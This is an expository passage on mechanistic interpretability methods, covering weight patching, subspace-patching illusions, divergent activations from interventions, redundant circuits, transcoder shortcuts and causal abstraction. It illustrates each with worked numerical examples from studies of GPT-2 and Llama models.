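In all of these tracing experiments, a module with an important activation may only be passing on what an earlier module produced. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish modules that produce information from those that pass it on by comparing a base model with a further-trained version. They keep the prompt the same, copy the weights of one attention head or neuron from the further-trained model into the base model, and measure how much of the new behaviour appears.

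Suppose further training changes one early neuron so that it writes 5 instead of 0 when a prompt asks for capital letters. A later head, whose weights stay the same, copies the neuron's output to where the model uses it. The table shows the value that reaches that point in the base model after each kind of patch.

| Part taken from the trained model | Its activation | Its weights |
|---|---|---|
| Early neuron | 5 | 5 |
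| Later head | 5 | 0 |

Activation patching gives both parts full credit. Weight patching gives credit only to the neuron, where training changed the model.

Sun and colleagues applied the method to instruction following, not to facts. They used base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 2 13B on six tasks, such as answering in capital letters or without commas. For each task, they averaged the difference between the residual stream with and without the instruction, which gave them a direction. They then scored how closely the model's state pointed in that direction:

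$$\text{score}_c = \frac{F(\text{base with } c \text{ swapped}) - F(\text{base})}{F(\text{tuned}) - F(\text{base})}$$

If this similarity $F$ is 0.2 in the base model, 0.7 in the tuned model and 0.3 after the swap, the component $c$ accounts for a fifth of the difference.

On the capital-letters task, activation patching identified mostly attention heads in the middle layers and neurons near them, while weight patching identified neurons in early layers, with little overlap between the two sets. Ablating a few of the top heads from activation patching sharply reduced performance, but restoring those heads in the base model brought back little of the behaviour. Ablating the early neurons from weight patching reduced performance more, and restoring them brought back much more of the behaviour. Sun and colleagues conclude that the early neurons are likely sources of the behaviour and the middle-layer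 heads collect and route what those neurons produce. Neurons in later layers then help turn the result into text.

They also traced the top 20 heads back to the neurons that supply them. On average, about 35% of these neurons were also on the weight-patching list, far more than expected by chance among hundreds of thousands of neurons. But both lists are biased toward neurons whose weights changed in training, so the overlap isn't fully independent evidence.

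The method is probably also somewhat biased towards neurons over heads. Sun and colleagues swap all of a neuron's input and output weights, but only a head's query and output weights, because several heads may share the same keys and values. A head whose behaviour changed through its key or value weights could therefore score too low.

Testing every neuron exactly would take about 25 hours for the smallest model, so they screened neurons with a gradient estimate that took six seconds. The estimate found 80% of the 1,000 most important neurons in that model but only 49% in the largest. The neuron rankings for the larger models are therefore fairly rough.

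### Weight swaps for newly learned facts

In an earlier study, *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to facts. They fine-tuned four models on invented information about films, such as which actors starred together. They then ran the original model but switched to the fine-tuned weights at chosen tokens. This changes only what the model does with the information that has already reached a token, whereas an activation patch overwrites that information.

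Using the new weights only at the first actor's name and the last token of the prompt restored nearly all of the fine-tuned model's performance, while using them everywhere else restored almost none. In some cases, either place alone was enough. The model can therefore attach the new fact to the name while reading it, as Meng and colleagues proposed, or retrieve the fact just before answering.

The balance between these routes varied by model. Retrieval at the last token was much stronger in Llama 3 and Gemma 1.1 than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia. The route through the name seemed strongest in GPT-2 XL, the main model in the original tracing work. Some of the disagreement about where facts are stored may therefore come from the choice of model as well as the choice of site.

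Nief and colleagues then tested which weights mattered at the last token by comparing a model that had learned the specific facts with one that had learned only the sentence style. In Gemma and Llama, most of the performance came from attention output matrices and from MLPs in the last quarter of the layers. In causal tracing, attention had mattered most at the last token. Both results can be right, because attention heads may carry the actor's name to the last token before the MLPs there supply the missing fact.

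These experiments show where the model uses weights that changed when it learned a fact. They required a second model with the same architecture that hadn't learned the fact, which fine-tuning provides. For a fact the model learned in its original training, such as the location of the Space Needle, the closest equivalent would be an earlier version of the model, but it would also differ in many unrelated ways.

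## When does finer access mislead, and when is a coarse account enough?

Editing a single layer can change a fact even when causal tracing finds little sign of the fact there. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, proposed that this happens because changing an activation along one chosen direction can switch on a pathway that is inactive in ordinary runs. The answer then changes as the researcher predicted, although the model doesn't normally use that direction to produce it. The same explanation applies to many other fine-grained experiments.

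### A direction the model doesn't use

In subspace patching, the researcher replaces only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction. Let $a_A$ and $a_B$ be the activations on two prompts and $v$ a direction of length 1. Patching from A into B gives

$$a_B^{\text{patched}} = a_B + (a_A \cdot v - a_B \cdot v)\, v$$

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and the module's output is twice the second. The first coordinate is 1 on prompt A and −1 on prompt B, but it doesn't affect anything later in the model. The second is 0 on both prompts. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction causally disconnected and the second dormant.

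The table shows what happens when we patch from A into B. The diagonal direction is $(0.71, 0.71)$, halfway between the two coordinates.

| Patch | Activation afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Both coordinates | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Diagonal direction | (0, 1) | 2 |

Only the diagonal patch changes the output. The disconnected coordinate supplies the difference between the prompts, and the dormant one supplies the route to the output. For a direction at an angle $\theta$ to the first coordinate, the change is

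$$\Delta y = w\,(d_A - d_B)\cos\theta\,\sin\theta$$

where $d$ is the disconnected coordinate and $w$ is the effect of the dormant one on the output. With $w = 2$ and a difference of 2, the change is largest at 45 degrees, where it equals 2. A search for the most effective direction will therefore tend to find this mixture.

The hidden layer of an MLP has many directions that could form such mixtures. In GPT-2 small, the down-projection reduces 3,072 neurons to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 independent directions are disconnected, meaning they don't affect the MLP's output. Makelov and colleagues tested the MLP in layer 8, which comes after the S-inhibition heads and before the name movers. Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP contributes little to indirect object identification (IOI).

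The experiment used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it changes the answer as predicted. The direction was supposed to carry the order of the two names. Patches were made between prompts such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and the same prompt with "John and Mary". If the patch works, the name movers attend to the wrong name and the model answers "John". In the table, a reduction of 100% means the average logit difference fell to zero.

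| Patch at the last token | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden activation of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without the part the name movers can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

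The direction in the MLP loses most of its effect without its disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the right answer. Makelov and colleagues even found a stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so finding such a direction is hardly evidence of what the trained MLP learned.

The direction in the residual stream passes the same checks. It also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most affects where the name movers attend, and the S-inhibition heads write to it. So finer access is not misleading in itself. Makelov and colleagues recommend looking for directions at bottlenecks such as the residual stream, because information from earlier modules cannot bypass the patch at that token.

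They found the same problem with facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching along one direction in an MLP could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but patching the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect. They then showed that a ROME edit in layers 20 to 35 is nearly equivalent to a change along one direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that change, it hardly raised the probability of the new answer. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway, regardless of where the model stores the fact. This would explain why Hase and colleagues found so little connection between tracing and editing.

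### Is the direction an illusion?

In the two-coordinate example, patching along the opposite diagonal, $(0.71, -0.71)$, changes the output from 0 to −2. The two diagonals could also be two real signals that cancel when both change together, like a name mover and a negative head in the same layer. This interpretation and the earlier one both fit every row of the table.

Makelov and colleagues think cancellation is the less likely explanation. They argue that almost any MLP between two communicating components should contain a direction like this, and that it would be surprising if all those MLPs contained signals that cancel almost perfectly. But they admit that calling a direction illusory assumes some idea of the true explanation, which nobody has defined precisely.

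In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the term altogether. Their main argument uses a small network from Makelov et al.'s paper, which turns an input $x$ into the hidden activation $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third. The output is always $x$, and the third coordinate is the obvious carrier of the signal.

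Suppose the input is 1 and we patch from an input of 5. Patching the third coordinate changes the output to 5. Patching the diagonal of the first two coordinates gives $(3, 2, 1)$, so the output is again $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. Wu and colleagues apply the test from the MLP experiment to the third coordinate. They split $(0, 0, 1)$ into a disconnected part, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, and a remainder, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with the remainder alone gives an output of only 1.8, so the third coordinate seems to fail the test even though it is the correct direction.

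However, the figure of 1.8 comes from leaving the remainder at its reduced length of 0.45. Makelov and colleagues define a patch with a vector of length 1, and rescaling the remainder to that length gives an output of 5. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the failure worse, but it does the opposite. After rescaling, the diagonal direction also passes, because only one direction affects this network's output and every remainder lies along it. The example therefore can't show whether the test works in a real MLP, where the remainder can lie anywhere in a 768-dimensional space.

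Wu and colleagues are still right about the more general point that ordinary activations also vary along disconnected directions, so a direction that carries real information may have a disconnected part. If the effect disappears when that part is removed, that is a good reason for suspicion, but it isn't proof.

They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, which they would count as a failure to find anything. The logit difference can also fall by a large fraction without changing the answer. For example, it halves if the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection. They argued that several components usually contribute to the same task, so three with an effect of nearly 50% each could together change the answer.

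The objection to the fact experiment seems stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction that makes the model give the other answer would pass, even if it worked for no other fact. The two groups disagree more about what to call the IOI results than about the results themselves. Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment and got nearly the same figures. Intervening in the residual stream changed about 70% of answers, and intervening in the MLP changed 4%.

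### Activations that never occur in an ordinary run

The diagonal patch produces $(0, 1)$, an activation that neither prompt produces. Other fine-grained interventions often have a similar effect. Suppose the activations for one kind of input fill a circle of radius 1 centred at the origin. The points $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are both on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of $(1, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can happen with most shapes except boxes whose sides are parallel to the coordinate axes.

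Grant and colleagues measured how far three common methods move activations from ordinary ones: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction, and patching with a variant of DAS. In every case, the changed activations were further from the ordinary ones than two samples of ordinary activations were from each other. They note that this doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong.

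Some departures are harmless. A change along a disconnected direction has no effect on the next step. A change can also be harmless if a later layer uses only the sign of a value. If the value is usually 5 in one context and 2 in another, patching 2 into the first context creates a combination the model never produces, but the sign is unchanged, so the later layer does the same thing as before. Whether a change is harmless depends on the claim. If two neurons' contributions cancel in the output, a change to both may matter for a claim about either neuron but not for a claim about the whole module.

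Grant and colleagues show a harmful case in a small network. Three neurons each output zero or a positive number, and a positive total means class A. Each class has two ordinary activations. The researcher adds the average difference between the classes to each class B activation.

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A example | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A example | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
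| Either B example | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B example, changed | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B example, changed | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The model now classifies both changed examples as class A. The first reaches that class only through neuron 3, which is inactive on every ordinary input, while the second does so through neuron 1, which an ordinary A example also uses. A researcher who looked only at the model's answers would count both as successes. Reading the neurons reveals the difference, so finer access can expose an error that a fine-grained intervention caused.

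Grant and colleagues also show that an intervention can seem harmless in one context and change the answer in another. Because nobody can test every context, they recommend reporting how far the changed activations are from ordinary ones. To reduce this distance, they added a penalty to DAS training that pulls each patched activation towards the average of ordinary activations with the same intended properties. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the distance without lowering accuracy. In an artificial task, patches trained with the penalty alone also transferred better to new classes. But a patched activation can be close to ordinary ones and still trigger an unused pathway.

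Coarse interventions can avoid producing activations that the model would not normally have. Suppose a researcher replaces the residual stream after some layer, at every token position, with its values from another prompt. As Mueller and colleagues point out in their survey, the rest of the model then runs exactly as it would have on that prompt. Every later activation is therefore ordinary, but the experiment doesn't show which part of the stream mattered.

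### Effects spread over many units

Dividing a model into small units creates another difficulty when many of them do the same job. Suppose 100 neurons each write 0.1 along the same direction, for a total of 10, and a later step caps that total at 5.

| Neurons ablated | Total | Output of the later step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 1 | 9.9 | 5 |
| 50 | 5 | 5 |
| 80 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

Ablating any one neuron changes nothing. Attribution also gives every neuron a score of zero, because the output is flat around a total of 10. Someone who tests the neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them matters, even though ablating the whole MLP would reveal the effect. Without the maximum, each neuron would account for 1% of the output, which could still be too little to pass a cut-off.

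The IOI experiments of Wu and colleagues contain a likely example. They trained a direction for name order at several places in layer 8 and measured how often patching it changed the answer as predicted. The attention output reached about 48%. Each head alone reached 0%, and the S-inhibition heads 8.6 and 8.10 together reached less than 20%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the information is spread across the layer's heads.

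The zeros arise partly because the measure counts only changed answers. A patch that lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 0.5 scores zero because "Mary" still has the higher logit, so each head could contribute a substantial share without changing any answers. A graded measure such as the logit difference would show these contributions, but it wouldn't help with the 100 neurons above, which the researcher has to ablate in groups.

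### Several circuits for one behaviour

Searches over small units can also find more than one circuit for the same task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for different IOI circuits. They required each circuit to work when every other connection in the model was set to zero. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

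Two of the resulting circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both chose the right name every time. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of all those in either circuit. Removing either circuit from the model reduced accuracy to about 46%, roughly what guessing between the two names would give. The researchers found similar pairs for eight other tasks. They conclude that a circuit is one of many valid accounts of a behaviour, and that researchers shouldn't describe it as the mechanism.

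However, the two circuits share twice as many connections as two random sets of the same sizes, which would have about 46 of the model's roughly 32,500 in common. Across 20 searches with the penalty, 11 connections appeared in every circuit, which would almost never happen by chance. With only those 11, the model chose the right name over 90% of the time.

Starting from these 11 connections, Chen and colleagues found a circuit of only three connections that was right 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input to the first MLP, then to the values of head 10.7 and to the output. This is odd because head 10.7 is a negative head that normally lowers the logit of "Mary".

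A likely explanation is that the isolated head attends equally to every position. Its queries and keys are cut off from the prompt, so its keys are all the same and softmax gives them equal weight. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once, so the head lowers the logit of "John" about twice as much. If this is right, the circuit gets the correct answer because the wrong name appears more often, while in the full model the same head makes the correct answer less likely. High accuracy in isolation would then be poor evidence that the model normally uses the circuit this way.

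Removing these three connections from the full model again shows how little a one-at-a-time test may reveal. Removing any one left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. This difference is hard to explain if the connections act only as a chain, because removing one would already stop any signal that has to pass through all three.

Chen and colleagues argue that none of the three is indispensable. But when they banned all three, they couldn't find a circuit for the whole task with accuracy above 80%. They succeeded only after splitting the task by which name comes first. Franco and colleagues had found that name mover 9.9 receives different signals in those two cases, so the whole task may combine two behaviours. Treating them as one could explain part of the disagreement between circuits.

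Stricter requirements on a circuit also leave fewer alternatives. Using another search method on IOI, Chen and colleagues compared circuits that only had to choose the right name with circuits that had to match the model's full distribution over next words. The least similar pair shared 6% of their connections in the first group and 34% in the second, so even the circuits that met the stricter requirement were far from identical.

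Some alternatives are to be expected because, if each connection adds a number to the final score, different sets of connections can have the same sum. For example, connections that contribute 3 and 1 have the same total as one that contributes 4. The totals don't even have to match, since the answer stays the same as long as the total is on the right side of zero. Twenty connections allow over a million subsets, and finer units increase that number enormously, which makes it easier to find several circuits that work. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Méloux and colleagues examined whether a behaviour has a unique mechanistic explanation, but in much simpler models and tasks.

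### Replacements that take a shortcut

Learned features are another source of error, because the network that produces them can reproduce a model's outputs without computing them in the same steps. Suppose a neuron in one layer computes $a$, which equals the input $x$ when $x$ is positive, and a neuron in the next layer computes $b = 2a$. At $x = 3$, $a$ is 3 and $b$ is 6.

Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder as their replacement, in which a feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. A single feature could therefore read $x$ and write both 3 and 6. This matches the model on every input and uses one active feature instead of two, so a training penalty on active features favours it.

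The explanation would still be wrong, because it has no step from $a$ to $b$. If a researcher sets $a$ to zero in the original model, $b$ also becomes zero. The replacement predicts that $b$ stays at 6, because its feature depends only on $x$. The researcher can detect this shortcut by changing $a$ in the original model, but not by comparing outputs on any amount of ordinary text.

Mueller and colleagues raise the same concern about learned units in general. Training can find a direction for a concept the model doesn't contain, as the direction in the random MLP suggests. This particular risk doesn't apply to heads and neurons because they are parts of the original computation, even when their roles are hard to describe.

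### When a coarse description is correct

A coarse description leaves out detail on purpose, so the existence of smaller parts doesn't make it false. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, give a precise condition for when it is correct. They compare a detailed model $L$, such as a neural network, with a simpler model $H$, such as a short algorithm. Each variable in the algorithm corresponds to a separate group of variables in the network, and a rule translates the group's values into the variable's value. The algorithm can ignore any variables that are left over. The condition is

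$$\tau\big(\text{Solve}(L_i)\big) = \text{Solve}\big(H_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

Here $L_i$ is the network after an intervention $i$, and $\text{Solve}$ gives the resulting values. The function $\tau$ translates those values into the algorithm's terms, and $\omega(i)$ is the matching intervention on the algorithm. Changing the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as making the matching change in the algorithm.

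Suppose a network adds three numbers, $p$, $q$ and $r$. It first computes $h_1 = p + q$ and $h_2 = r$, and outputs $h_1 + h_2$. One possible algorithm adds $p$ and $q$ first, and another adds $q$ and $r$ first. Both always give the right sum, so no one could tell from the outputs alone which one the network uses.

Now run the network on $(1, 2, 3)$ and patch in values from $(10, 20, 40)$.

| Algorithm's intermediate variable | Matching value in the network | Algorithm's prediction | Network's output |
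|---|---|---|---|
| $p + q$ | $h_1$ | 30 + 3 = 33 | 30 + 3 = 33 |
| $q + r$ | $h_2$ | 1 + 60 = 61 | 3 + 40 = 43 |

The first alignment passes this test and would pass with any other numbers. The second fails, even if we match $q + r$ with both hidden values together, because those values don't determine $q + r$. The inputs $(1, 2, 3)$ and $(2, 1, 3)$ both give hidden values of 3 and 3, but $q + r$ is 5 for the first input and 4 for the second.

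The right unit may also be larger than a neuron. Suppose the network spreads $h_1$ over 100 neurons that each hold a hundredth of it. Patching all 100 changes the output from 6 to 33, which matches the algorithm. Patching only one changes its value from 0.03 to 0.30 and the output to 6.27, which doesn't match any change to a variable in the algorithm. The coarse account in terms of $p + q$ is correct, even though no single neuron holds $p + q$.

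Geiger and colleagues built a small network to illustrate this. It decides whether two pairs of shapes are alike, meaning that the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the results. Each check corresponds to a group of four neurons, and all the other hidden neurons can be ignored. The condition holds for every possible swap between inputs. When they instead train a network on the task, its individual neurons may not line up with the two checks, but earlier work found that DAS could learn a rotation of the activations that lines up with them.

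A description can also merge several values of one variable. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. Saying that the bird pecked because the target was crimson would be misleading, and the coarser description "red" explains the peck better, because the bird would also have pecked at a scarlet target.

Real models rarely meet the condition exactly, so researchers usually report the share of swaps that give the predicted answer. Wu and colleagues measured the directions for name order this way. A score of 70% supports an account as a good approximation, but the network still gave a different answer in 30% of the swaps.

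An account that passes the test may not be the only correct one. Two algorithms can both pass even if they differ in their level of detail or in how they divide the same activations. The result also depends on how freely researchers may choose the translation. Sutter and colleagues, in a 2025 study cited by Grant and colleagues, argue that a sufficiently flexible nonlinear translation can match almost any algorithm to a network. A match is much more informative when the translation is simple and the researcher tests it on new examples.

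### Choosing a unit for the question

Mueller and colleagues offer four criteria for choosing among units that could each be legitimate. A good explanation uses few parts, covers a wide range of inputs, captures the behaviour of interest and little else, and stays faithful to the original model. These criteria often conflict. Treating the whole model as one unit covers every input but explains nothing. Smaller units tend to be more selective, but there are more of them to search, and learned units may be less faithful.

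The best compromise depends on what the researcher wants to do.

| Aim | What matters besides small size, breadth and selectivity | Units that often suit it |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a behaviour | Faithfulness, and whether people can understand the units | Learned directions, such as SAE features |
| Test a specific hypothesis | Whether interventions have the predicted effects | Learned subspaces, sometimes neurons |
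| Locate or edit a behaviour | Performance after the change | Whole layers or modules, sometimes neurons |

The survey's negative assessment of neurons as explanations may need some revision given Arora and colleagues' later results with hidden MLP neurons. Understandability is also hard to measure, as Mueller and colleagues acknowledge.

Whole layers are recommended mainly for narrowing a search or choosing where to edit. They are a reasonable choice for editing, because a researcher can try each layer and compare the results. They work less well for narrowing a search when effects within a layer cancel out.

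In the IOI task, one direction in the residual stream is enough to tell whether GPT-2 small has computed the order of the names by the end of layer 8. Finding out which heads put the information there requires access to head outputs, preferably in groups as well as one at a time. Explaining how the information then changes where the name mover heads attend also requires changing those heads' queries separately from their values.
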